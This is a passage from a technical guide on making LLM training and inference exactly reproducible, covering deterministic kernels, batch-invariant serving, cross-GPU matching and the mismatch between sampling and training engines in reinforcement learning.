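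Qiang and colleagues measured a loss of up to 37.9% in backward-pass throughput. They reduced the waiting by changing what each block does first, which made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times faster on H800 GPUs. Each block can instead store its contribution separately, so that the GPU can add the contributions in order afterwards. No block waits, but this takes more memory and an extra pass over the data, according to *TurboPairFormer* (2026), which uses the method to train protein-folding models.

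These slowdowns apply to attention alone, which is only part of a training step. *FoldAttention* (2026) presents a kernel whose result doesn't depend on the order of addition, and reports that a whole training step for a 1-billion-parameter model took within 0.5% of the time it took with ordinary kernels. Three runs of 2,000 steps gave identical weights. Rhyner and colleagues cite a 2% slowdown for the deterministic mode of NVIDIA's Megatron Core. The slowdown can be much larger with standard tools. In their own tests on AMD GPUs, their method was up to 1.24 times faster than ordinary bf16 training but up to 1.70 times faster than PyTorch's deterministic mode.

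Large developers may already consider deterministic training worthwhile despite its drawbacks. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end.

The last setting, `NCCL_ALGO`, stops NCCL from selecting an algorithm automatically. The ring algorithm always adds in the same order if the GPUs, buckets and connections stay the same. It can be slower than the algorithm NCCL would have selected, especially on nodes where the network switch can do some of the adding.

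Training twice for 20 steps and comparing hashes of the weights is a useful test of the settings before a long run. Comparing losses isn't enough, because rounding in the log can hide early differences, as it did in the pretraining test.

Exact repetition also takes computing time that could go to more seeds. If deterministic settings make training take 20% longer, five deterministic runs take as much computing time as six ordinary ones. For a study that asks whether DPO makes a model easier to jailbreak, the sixth seed is probably worth more than exact repeatability. Exact repeats are still worthwhile for debugging and audits.

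Chang and colleagues also couldn't have used deterministic settings to find out whether ZeRO-1 was safe. Their two reference runs would have been identical, so any change in the order of addition would have failed the check. A team still needs to know how much ordinary runs vary to judge whether a small difference matters.

### Stopping and resuming

Long runs often stop because a machine fails or a job reaches its time limit. A checkpoint that stores only the weights is enough to use the model but not to continue the run exactly. The program also needs:

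- the optimizer states and the position in the learning-rate schedule;
- the state of every random generator, on every process;
- the position in the data, including any examples that the loader has already read but not used.

The last item is often missing. Many loaders restart at the beginning of the current pass and skip ahead, which works only if they shuffle the data the same way again. Donaghy and colleagues instead save the position directly in their checkpoints, which record the number of documents read from each source, the current pass through each source, the state of the generator that mixes the sources, and any text left over from the last document. None of this depends on the number of GPUs, so a different cluster can continue with the same data.

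One team's training run took almost a month and had to restart six times. Each time, the team went back to the latest checkpoint and repeated the steps completed since then. The team had stored a hash of the model's state at every step, so it could check that the repeated steps gave exactly the same result. Computing the hashes added about six seconds to each step because the program copied the model to the CPU. A smaller project could store a hash only with each checkpoint and still test a restart.

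### Other GPUs and other GPU counts

These settings are all meant for a second run that uses the same GPU model, number of GPUs, and software versions. Matching runs across different hardware requires new kernels, which several groups have built.

Donaghy and colleagues wrote every operation so that it adds numbers in the same order on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and CPUs. Some chips calculate *a* × *b* + *c* with one rounding and others with two, and Apple GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero. For each of these smaller differences, the team chose one rule and applied it on all the hardware.

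An outsider can then check any step of the run on a single machine. The checking program does the work of the cluster's GPUs one at a time and adds their gradients in the same order as the cluster did. The results match because the program imitates the original layout, so they don't show that a cluster of another size would have produced the same run. Rhyner and colleagues note that OPEN-1B claims to work with any number of devices but reports no such replay.

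Training OPEN-1B this way was 6.8 times slower than with ordinary PyTorch on one node and 5.2 times slower on six. Adding gradients between nodes in a fixed order took 1.13 times as long as NCCL with two nodes, but 3.54 times as long with six. The method combines nodes in pairs, so it works best when the number of nodes is a power of two.

CertiSum keeps the order of addition from changing a total by not rounding until the sum is complete. It works with a 4-bit number format called MXFP4, in which 32 numbers share a scale and each is a small multiple of it. Products of these numbers are whole multiples of a common unit. A GPU's 32-bit running total can hold whole numbers up to about 16.8 million without rounding, so if the absolute values of the products, measured in that unit, add up to less than that, every order gives the same total. In a test on web text, 99.2% of matrix multiplication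 results met this condition. CertiSum checks for it during training and uses slower exact arithmetic where it can't confirm that the condition holds.

Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and got the same weights, bit for bit. They also moved a run between one, two and four AMD GPUs, using a different form of parallelism each time, and it still matched a run that had stayed on one GPU. With ordinary 4-bit training, the results changed right after the first move. For the runs to match, they also had to keep the batches the same and divide the loss by one total for the whole batch, which avoids the averaging problem above.

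The evidence is weaker for GPU brand and GPU count together. In the comparison between AMD and NVIDIA, the four GPUs divided the work without splitting any sum between them. Both tests used next-token prediction on web text and code, not preference learning. Most alignment experiments also use bf16, which CertiSum doesn't cover.

| System | Runs that match exactly | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core, as cited by Rhyner and colleagues | Same GPUs, same layout | 2% more time |
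| EasyScale, as cited by Rhyner and colleagues | Different numbers of data-parallel GPUs | Under 1% more time, but 236% across GPU types |
| OPEN-1B, by Donaghy and colleagues | Different hardware that imitates the original layout | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long |
| CertiSum, by Rhyner and colleagues | Different GPU brands and counts, in 4-bit training | 11.8% to 60.5% more time with larger inputs |

The costs aren't directly comparable, because each system has a different baseline.

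A group with ordinary tools should avoid changing GPUs halfway through a comparison. If the first half of a study ran on eight H200s and the second half has to run on four A100s, the group should first repeat a few of the old runs on the new machines with the same seeds. Chang and colleagues did this when they changed only the sharding setting, and their twelve repeats showed how little the change mattered.

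## Getting the same samples from the model whatever the batch

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely token instead of sampling at random. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, at temperature 0 and with 1,000 tokens per answer. The lab got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

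All the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, which gave Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 of them placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Those 992 answers must have diverged from one another many more times after that.

### Why other people's requests matter

When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was identical every time. This is evidence against the common explanation that samples differ because GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order. That order can affect results when threads use atomic additions, but generating text normally involves none, unlike the backward pass of attention.

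The batch changes because a server running vLLM or SGLang processes many requests together and admits new ones as others finish. A request may share the GPU with three others at one moment and forty the next, and fast kernels adapt their calculations to that number. In another test, the lab multiplied one row of a matrix on its own, then again together with 2,047 other rows. The other rows should not affect the first row's result, but the two results differed by up to 1,669. The test used much larger numbers than a language model would, with products of up to a million. Each version of the calculation gave the same result whenever the lab repeated it.

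A server is deterministic if every request arrives in the same way, but each user controls only their own requests. Batch invariance means a request's result doesn't depend on which other requests the server processes with it.

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how load affects a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's answers to GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The model ran at temperature 0 in standard SGLang, with few, many or all of the problems in progress at once. The wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% because the changes mostly cancelled out. A researcher who needs only the average score could ignore this variation, but it matters in experiments that require the same text.

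### Fixing the order of addition

Three operations in a language model add up long lists of numbers, and Thinking Machines Lab had to fix the order in each.

**Normalisation** rescales the vector that represents a token, using the sum of its squared entries. The simplest method gives each vector to one GPU core. This leaves many cores idle when the batch is small, so fast kernels split each vector over several cores and combine the partial sums, which changes the order of the additions. The lab never splits a vector. It accepts the idle cores because small batches finish quickly anyway.

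**Matrix multiplication** divides its output into tiles and gives each tile to a core. A 1,024 by 1,024 output has only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to keep a large GPU busy. A library may then split each sum across cores, or use smaller tiles with a different hardware instruction, which may add the numbers in a different order. The lab compiled one configuration and used it for every batch size. This was about 20% slower than cuBLAS.

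**Attention** is harder because it adds over all the earlier tokens, which the server can divide in different ways. The server caches each token's key and value (the vectors that attention reads) to avoid recomputing them. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and a text has 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones. If the kernel handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens are new, it needs only four blocks, so it groups the additions differently. The lab solves this by putting the new keys and values in the cache before the kernel runs, so that the kernel always reads one continuous list.

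Generating one token at a time leaves little work to spread over the cores unless the kernel also splits the list of earlier tokens. Many kernels choose the number of parts to suit the batch, so they might split 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 or two of 500. The lab fixed the size of each part instead. With a size of 256, the 1,000 tokens make three full parts and one of 232, and the first boundary is always in the same place. If the lab had fixed the number of parts at four, the boundaries would move when the server processed the same token as part of a 2,000-token prompt.

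With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with the smaller Qwen3-8B on one GPU, ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short responses. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds.

### Two identical reinforcement-learning runs

Less than two weeks later, SGLang's developers added a deterministic mode based on the lab's kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that they also had to change how SGLang splits long prompts. Suppose it can process 8,192 prompt tokens at once and has two prompts of 6,000 tokens each. It would normally take all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. If attention works in parts of 2,048 tokens, this split falls 144 tokens into the second prompt's second part, and its position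 depends on the length of the first prompt. The deterministic mode splits prompts only at multiples of 2,048 tokens.

Reinforcement learning also needs varied responses, so the policy has to sample above temperature 0. PyTorch's usual sampling function can draw different tokens for the same request when the batch changes. SGLang's replacement uses a hash function and the request's seed to produce a number $u$ between 0 and 1 for each possible token. It converts $u$ to noise with the formula $-\log(-\log u)$, adds the noise to the token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with its original probability.

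For example, suppose token A has a probability of 70% and token B 30%, and the hash gives 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B:

- A: −0.36 − 0.48 = −0.84
- B: −1.20 + 2.25 = 1.05

SGLang picks B, and will pick it again given the same seed and probabilities. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* documentation gives 42 as the default seed. In GRPO, each response to a prompt needs a different seed. Otherwise the responses would all be the same, and the algorithm would have nothing to compare.

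Xin and colleagues later found that this method can fail. SGLang's seeded rollouts changed in all 20 tests where another request in the batch used temperature 0 or top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens. They stayed the same when every request used ordinary temperature sampling. A group that wants repeatable rollouts should therefore avoid running evaluations with other sampling settings on the same server.

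LMSYS worked with the developers of slime, a reinforcement-learning framework that connects SGLang to the Megatron training engine. Initially, repeated runs gave the same rollouts and losses for the first few iterations. The team then made the gradient step deterministic with settings much like those in the previous section, and two GRPO runs on Qwen3-8B produced identical curves.

Matching curves alone don't prove that the weights were identical, but slime's *Reproducibility* page says the framework can repeat a run bit for bit, and it includes a script for checking this. The script trains a smaller Qwen model on GSM8K, where a program can check the answers, so it doesn't test a learned reward model.

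### vLLM's mode and the cost of both

Setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` turns on a similar mode in vLLM. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation still describes it as a beta feature and lists these hardware requirements:

- NVIDIA: compute capability 8.0 or higher, which includes the A100 and newer data-centre GPUs but not the V100s that OpenAI used in 2019.
- AMD: three generations of Instinct GPUs (gfx90a, gfx942 and gfx950).
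- Intel: GPUs that support Triton, using Triton's attention kernel.

The developers have tested many models, including Llama 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 1B. The Pythia models from the 2024 RLHF rebuild aren't on the list. They may still work, but a group would have to check.

When tensor parallelism splits a model over several GPUs, vLLM also fixes the order in which the GPUs add their results. This currently requires the size of the data being added to be a multiple of 16 bytes, which rules out, for example, a 16-bit model whose width isn't a multiple of 8. All the tested models meet this requirement.

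Estimates of the slowdown vary widely:

| Measured by | Software | Model and GPUs | Time compared with the standard mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | vLLM with the lab's kernels | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 2.1 times, then 1.6 times with better attention |
| LMSYS | SGLang's mode | Qwen3-8B, one H200 | 1.24 to 1.46 times (two fastest attention kernels) |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang's mode | Models of 30 and 70 billion parameters, four H100s | 1.59 to 6.34 times |
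| Xin and colleagues | vLLM's mode | Same models and GPUs | 2.83 to 10.3 times |

The first two rows show the total time for a fixed set of requests, and the last two show the waiting time per output token. The longest waits come from overloaded servers, where the queue kept growing. Xin and colleagues were also testing a faster method of their own, but their results still suggest that the 34% average slowdown LMSYS reports for its two fastest attention kernels shouldn't be assumed for a large model on several GPUs.

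The Detent method relies on the fact that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. Results change with the batch because the engine uses batch size to choose between kernels. Detent fixes the few values that control this choice, tuning them for the expected workload before the server starts. Time per token was only 1.04 to 1.17 times that of the standard mode. For each of three models, all 512 seeded rollouts matched bit for bit when the researchers changed the batch. The values have to stay fixed, though, and values tuned for one kind of workload can be slow for another. In the worst case, responses took 4.17 times as long as with the right values.

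Other systems control the batch and leave most kernels unchanged. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed size, while *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size for each deployment and protects only the requests that need it. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text with the usual fast kernels, checks the tokens against a repeatable calculation and rolls back if they differ. This suits a server where few requests need exact repetition. Xin and colleagues found that their version of LLM-42 took 3.9 to 5.1 times as long as Detent when every request needed exact repetition, as in a repeatable reinforcement-learning run.

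### A different number of GPUs

A batch-invariant server can still give different answers on eight GPUs than on four. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) traces this to how tensor parallelism splits matrices. In some layers, each GPU computes different outputs, so the number of GPUs doesn't matter. In others, each GPU computes part of every output and the GPUs then add their parts together, so changing the number of GPUs changes how the additions are grouped.

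Suppose an output is the sum of 256, 1, 1 and 1, and the computer rounds to bf16 after every addition. One GPU adding from left to right gets 256. With two GPUs, the first adds 256 and 1 and gets 256, the second adds 1 and 1 and gets 2, and the total is 258.

Zhang and colleagues always add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. A single GPU and four GPUs with one number each therefore both calculate (256 + 1) + (1 + 1) and get 258. Their ICML 2026 paper proves that this works whenever the number of GPUs is a power of two and the work divides evenly.

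The team tested it with one, two, four and eight GPUs and three batch sizes, using fixed seeds. Qwen3-8B answered each of 30 competition mathematics problems under all 12 combinations:

| Kernels | Average number of different responses per problem |
|---|---|
| Standard bf16 | 12.00 |
| Batch-invariant | 7.87 |
| Batch-invariant with additions in pairs | 1 |

The middle figure makes sense because the batch-invariant kernels worked only with one or two GPUs. The order of addition doesn't affect the sum of two GPUs' results, but it can affect the sum of four. One response for each of the two smaller set-ups and three for each of the two larger ones would make eight. vLLM's current mode also fixes the order for larger groups, so each set-up's responses should not depend on the batch, but they can still differ between set-ups.

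The full method took 22% to 63% more time than standard bf16 on four H20 GPUs. Even with it, responses changed again when memory was short, because vLLM split long prompts in ways the team couldn't turn off. For one 32-billion-parameter model, the team had to process requests one at a time.

A group that only wants more speed can often avoid the problem by running more copies of the server without changing the number of GPUs per copy. Zhang and colleagues point out that this changes only the batch each copy receives, which batch-invariant kernels can handle.

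### A different type of GPU

Yuan and colleagues found the standard deviation of 9 percentage points in accuracy across GPU types, GPU counts and batch sizes with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning. The length of its responses to the same problem had an average standard deviation of 9,189 tokens. Two models that don't reason at length had standard deviations below 2 points in accuracy and of roughly 120 to 210 tokens in length. On a larger set of 500 problems, the reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1 point. The 9-point figure therefore reflects both long responses and a small test set.

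Their remedy is to calculate in 32 bits. Storing the weights in that format as well takes about twice the time and memory of bf16, so they wrote LayerCast, which stores most of the weights in 16 bits and converts each layer's weights to 32 bits just before using them. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full 32-bit generation, and fewer than 3.4% of the responses in their test still differed between set-ups.

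More precise arithmetic makes differences rarer but doesn't remove them. Even with 32-bit arithmetic, one reasoning model's responses differed somewhere on 30% of the hardest programming problems. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, attribute this to near-ties between the two likeliest tokens, whose gap they measured at 2.6 million positions. At about 1% of positions, the likeliest token was at most 10% more probable than the runner-up, and smaller gaps were proportionally rarer. Making the rounding errors ten times smaller therefore prevents about nine in ten of the changes, but the remaining errors can still change the output at closer ties.

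Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that combine 32-bit arithmetic with a fixed order of addition. They ran three models at temperature 0 on an A100, an L40S and an H100, using four sets of problems. With ordinary bf16, between 31% and 100% of the responses in a set differed between at least two of the GPUs. With LayerCast, the figure was at most 0.51%. With their own kernels, only one response differed in all the tests, and it differed because they hadn't replaced the attention kernel. Their version was also 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast, but they tested it only on single GPUs.

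They also found a difference caused by the prompt rather than by arithmetic. Llama 3.2's chat template adds the date to the prompt, so test runs that continued past midnight used different prompts. In one case this changed 37.6% of the responses and looked just like a hardware effect. A container image wouldn't have prevented it, because the date comes from the machine's clock.

### Rollouts, reward scores and judges

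These tests used mathematics, science and programming problems and one question about a physicist, so they don't show how much the batch would change refusal rates or learned reward scores. But a preference-learning run uses the same arithmetic, and the server can affect the run at several points.

Rollouts are the most sensitive, because they become training data. A group that doesn't use a deterministic mode can still save its rollouts so that others can check the gradient calculation on the same text, as the team that rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 program did with recorded responses. But others can't use the saved text to see what the policy would have written after a change to the recipe.

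**Reward-model scores** can change even without a near-tie between tokens, because rounding can alter the score directly. These changes are usually too small to affect the conclusion, but they are enough to prevent two runs from producing identical weights. verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* solves this by having the reward model process one request at a time, which makes the batch irrelevant but could be very slow in a large run. verl also gives each copy of the rollout server its own seed, so the number of copies must stay the same between runs too.

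**DPO** needs such a server before evaluation only if a model writes or labels the preference pairs, and the group can store those pairs.

**Judge models** need the same care as the policy. A group that runs an open-weight judge on its own machines can use a batch-invariant mode and keep the GPU type and tensor-parallel size fixed. A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict has more chances to diverge than one that answers with a single letter.

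A group can't ensure that a judge on a company's servers, such as the GPT-3.5 judge in the 2024 RLHF rebuild, gives the same output whatever the batch. The company chooses the kernels and GPUs, and other customers' requests affect the batch. Neither temperature 0 nor a fixed seed solves the problem. The group can instead send a sample of the comparisons several times and report how often the verdict changes. If 3% of verdicts change between identical requests, the group needs more evidence before treating a one-point difference between two models as real.

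## Matching the sampling engine to the training engine

Even when the sampling engine produces the same rollouts on every run and the training engine computes the same gradients, the two can assign different probabilities to the same token. PPO and GRPO then train the policy on samples from a slightly different policy, although they are meant to train it on its own.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B's answer to a competition mathematics problem. The sampling engine, which always picked the most likely token, generated "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The training engine had the same weights and agreed closely on most of these tokens, but after "The problem states" its most likely next token was a colon and a line break, with a probability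 of 56%, rather than "that".

### Two ratios for every token

PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch of rollouts, so they have to track how far the policy has moved since the batch was written. Yu and colleagues separate this movement from the disagreement between the engines:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t\mid h_t;\theta)}{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t\mid h_t;\theta_{\text{old}})} \qquad\qquad k_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t\mid h_t;\theta_{\text{old}})}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(y_t\mid h_t;\theta_{\text{old}})}$$

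Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $h_t$ is the prompt plus the response so far. The weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$ produced the rollout, and $\theta$ are the current weights. The update ratio $\rho_t$ compares the training engine before and after an update, while the mismatch ratio $k_t$ compares the sampling and training engines under the same weights.

Suppose the sampling engine gave a token a probability of 20%, and the training engine gives it 22% under the same weights and 24.2% after an update. The mismatch between the engines and the update each multiply the probability by 1.1, so the token is now 1.21 times as likely as when the sampling engine drew it. PPO normally clips only the update ratio. That ratio is 1.1, which is within the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, but the full ratio of 1.21 is outside it.

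*AReaL-TIK* (2026), a paper on GPU kernels for reinforcement learning, suggests a check for synchronous runs, where the sampling engine always receives the newest weights before it generates. Before the first update, the sampling and training engines should give every token the same log-probability. Any difference must come from the engines, because the policy hasn't changed yet.

The cause isn't always GPU arithmetic. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, list two simpler causes:

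- Altered probabilities. If top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens that together hold 10% of the probability, a token with 45% is actually drawn 50% of the time. An engine that still reports 45% hides the difference.
- Different tokens. A model might write "unsafe" as "un" and "safe", while the tokenizer turns the same text into one token. Passing token numbers to the training engine instead of text avoids this.

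### How small errors add up

Suppose the engines' log-probabilities for each token differ by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 1% of the probability. The log-probability of a response is the sum over its tokens, so the standard deviation of the total error grows with the square root of the length. For 2,000 tokens it is 0.01 × √2000, or about 0.45. Since $e^{0.45}$ is about 1.6, the two engines' probabilities for the whole response will typically differ by a factor of about 1.6.

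The same errors give a factor of 2.4 over 8,000 tokens but only 1.08 over 53, the length of the summaries in the 2024 RLHF rebuild. They therefore probably affect preference-learning experiments with short responses less than experiments with long mathematical reasoning, which most studies of this problem use.

Real errors are less regular. In a GRPO run, Zhong and colleagues found that the average difference between the two engines was small in every batch, but the log-probabilities of some individual tokens differed by nearly 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

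A large total difference in log-probability doesn't necessarily harm training. Li and colleagues sampled from a model compressed to 8-bit numbers, and the two engines' log-probabilities for long responses differed by 8.9, a factor of more than 7,000 in probability. With a suitable correction, the resulting bias in the updates was no larger than ordinary gradient noise.

### VeXact, a sampling engine with no mismatch

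A reinforcement-learning run can collapse because of a bad learning rate, a flawed reward or a mismatch between the sampling and training engines, and the training curves may look alike in all three cases. Zhong and colleagues built VeXact, a small sampling engine for verl, to isolate the effect of the mismatch. It gives every token exactly the same log-probability as the FSDP training engine.

VeXact and FSDP run the same Hugging Face model code with the same kernels. The two engines process different batches, so the kernels are batch-invariant. The attention kernel also never splits its list of earlier tokens. VeXact keeps some common speed-ups, such as processing long prompts in chunks. Its developers call the throughput reasonable but give no figures.

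They first compared VeXact with vLLM using REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes one update from each batch. The update ratio is then always 1, so PPO's clipping can't hide the effect of the mismatch. One of the models was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts.

With vLLM, this model's training reward rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 after step 280. Its score on a competition mathematics test fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a test score of 0.534. An ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model was also much more stable with VeXact.

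This is strong evidence that a mismatch alone can cause a collapse, although the REINFORCE comparisons used only one seed. The team repeated its later GRPO comparison with two more seeds and with a Llama model, and VeXact was the more stable engine each time.

### Two common settings that both fail

For GRPO, the team made four updates from each batch, which requires an old probability for every token. That probability usually comes from either recomputation, in which the training engine scores the finished rollouts again before the first update, or bypass, in which the program uses the probability that the sampling engine reported. PPO's clipping therefore applies only to the update ratio under recomputation, but to the product of both ratios under bypass.

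| Set-up | Training reward of Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|
| VeXact | Stayed around 0.93 |
| vLLM with recomputation | Fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, and was near zero after step 1,665 |
| vLLM with bypass | Fell to about 0.4 |

Recomputation treats the tokens as if the training engine had drawn them. Zhong and colleagues found that this distorts the loss more for tokens with worse-than-average rewards than for tokens with better-than-average rewards. The errors therefore don't cancel out over a batch.

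Bypass uses the correct sampling probability, but the gradient still improves the policy as the training engine computes it, and that improvement may not carry over to the sampling engine. In the first ten steps of a GSM8K run, 17.3% of token log-probabilities moved in the wrong direction, for example falling after a good reward. With VeXact none did, though the test was very short. This result is surprising because all tokens share the same weights, so an update that helps one can easily hurt another.

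The usual warning signs don't always reveal the problem. With recomputation, the KL divergence between the old and current policies stayed close to VeXact's for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling. Both sets of probabilities in this divergence come from the training engine, so it doesn't measure disagreement with the sampling engine.

Researchers need to compare the two engines directly. According to *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026), verl logs several measurements at every step, including the KL divergence between the engines, the variance of the mismatch ratio and the correlation between the two sets of probabilities. The largest difference on a single token is also worth logging, because an average over thousands of tokens can hide it.

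### Other exact matches

Thinking Machines Lab had already used its batch-invariant kernels for a similar test. It trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems three times, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens:

- With no correction, the loss spiked around step 318, the KL divergence between the engines jumped and the reward collapsed.
- With importance weighting, which adjusts each gradient for the difference between the engines, training went smoothly. The divergence stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes.
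- With engines that matched bit for bit, training also went smoothly and the divergence was always zero.

The lab's training collapse is consistent with the VeXact results, but its second run shows that an exact match isn't always necessary. The lab did only one run of each kind, so the test can't show which of the two successful methods is better.

vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* (November 2025) describes a match between vLLM and TorchTitan, a PyTorch training framework. The developers checked every kernel in the forward pass, imported vLLM's versions into TorchTitan and wrote the matching backward passes. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, with a reward for correct answers. Over 100 steps, the matched run learned faster and reached a higher reward than a run in which the two engines used different kernels.

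The matched run was also 2.4 times slower. It ran on a single machine, with the engines alternating, whereas large projects usually run both engines at once. The two frameworks still had separate copies of the model code, and vLLM's developers warn that a small change to either copy would break the match.

*Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a newer framework that gets a difference of exactly zero between SGLang and its training engine in supported configurations, again with some loss of speed. After SGLang finishes each response, it scores the whole text again in one pass, as the training engine does. The zero difference is measured on this second score, so it doesn't by itself prove that SGLang drew the tokens from exactly the same probabilities.

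### Correcting the gradients

Importance weighting leaves the engines unchanged and multiplies each token's gradient by its mismatch ratio. If the training engine assigns a token twice the probability that the sampling engine does, the token's gradient is doubled, because the sampling engine draws that token half as often as the training engine would.

A few extreme ratios can dominate a batch, so most methods limit them. If the limit is 2 and a token has a ratio of 5, truncation reduces the token's weight to 2, while masking drops the token. A program can also multiply the ratios of all the tokens in a response and truncate or mask the response as a whole. This accounts for errors that build up over the response, but long responses reach the limit more often.

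Researchers disagree about which version of the correction works. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), token-level truncation only delayed a collapse, while masking whole responses prevented it. In *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), however, only token-level truncation prevented a collapse with Qwen3-4B-Base, and most of the other corrections led to a worse collapse than no correction.

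The two teams used different models, so neither result gives a general rule. Zhong and colleagues came closest to VeXact's curve by truncating single tokens and also rejecting responses with too much total mismatch. Rejecting responses by the mismatch ratio worked better than using the product of both ratios, which also penalises responses for changes in the policy since they were sampled. They could identify the closest settings only because they had VeXact to compare with.

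Yu and colleagues argue that a single limit for all tokens is the wrong design. The same disagreement between engines changes the ratio far more for an uncertain token than for a confident one:

$$k_t = p_t + (1-p_t)\,e^{\varepsilon_t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the training engine's probability for the token, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the difference between the engines' log-odds. If $\varepsilon_t$ is 0.5, a token with a probability of 30% has a ratio of 1.45, but a token with a probability of 99% has a ratio of 1.006. A fixed limit on the ratio therefore mostly affects uncertain tokens. Their method, calibrated importance sampling, sets the limit at $1 + 2.3(1-p_t)$, which is 2.61 for the first token and 1.023 for the second.

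They trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K and measured average accuracy on five mathematics tests, with three seeds for each method:

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| FP16 arithmetic | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Truncating single tokens | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Masking whole responses | 31.2% | 36.1% | 68.7% |
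| Exact ratio, no limit | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Masking single tokens (IcePop) | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

The paper's own method did best on all three models, but on DeepSeek-V2-Lite its lead over IcePop was smaller than the spread between seeds. The uncorrected runs ended slightly more accurate than the starting models, so the experiments compared small gains in accuracy and did not test whether the corrections prevent collapse.

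### FP16 instead of bf16

bf16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 spends more of them on precision. After 1, the next number is about 1.0078 in bf16 and 1.00098 in FP16, so rounding errors are eight times smaller. The price is a narrower range. FP16 can't represent numbers above about 65,500, and very small gradients round to zero. Training software usually solves the second problem by multiplying the loss by a large number and dividing the gradients by the same number afterwards.

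Qi and colleagues found that FP16 reduced the mismatch over whole responses by a factor of about 24. They then tested reinforcement learning on 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Because the model could already solve every problem some of the time, a sound algorithm should eventually train it to solve nearly all of them.

In BF16, plain GRPO collapsed after reaching 73% accuracy in verl and 84% in Oat, another framework. With truncated token weights, it reached 82% and 88%, respectively, before collapsing. Masking whole responses kept training stable but slow, and accuracy peaked at 95%. In FP16, even a basic policy-gradient algorithm with importance weights did better than all of these, and the best accuracy was 99%.

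Sampling precision mattered too. When the team trained in bf16 but sampled in 32 bits, the run was stable, although sampling took nearly three times as long. Because the training engine and the algorithm stayed the same, this supports the view that rounding caused the collapses.

Later papers report less benefit from FP16. Zhang, Li and colleagues include it among the precision changes that they and others found insufficient to prevent collapse. In tests by Yu and colleagues, FP16 improved average accuracy by at most 0.3 points. This is weaker evidence against FP16 than it looks, because their bf16 runs hadn't collapsed, which left little for FP16 to fix. FP16 is still easy to try because most training software already supports it.

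### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny rounding error can lead to a large error. At each layer, a small network scores the experts and selects the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied, the engines may select different ones, and the token then passes through different weights.

Yu and colleagues recorded which experts the sampling and training engines chose in Qwen1.5-MoE, which has 24 layers. The engines disagreed at an average of 3.7 layers per token and agreed at every layer for only 8% of tokens. Among the most likely tokens at each position, 9.9% of the log-probabilities differed by more than 0.5 between the engines, compared with 0.003% in a similar model without experts.

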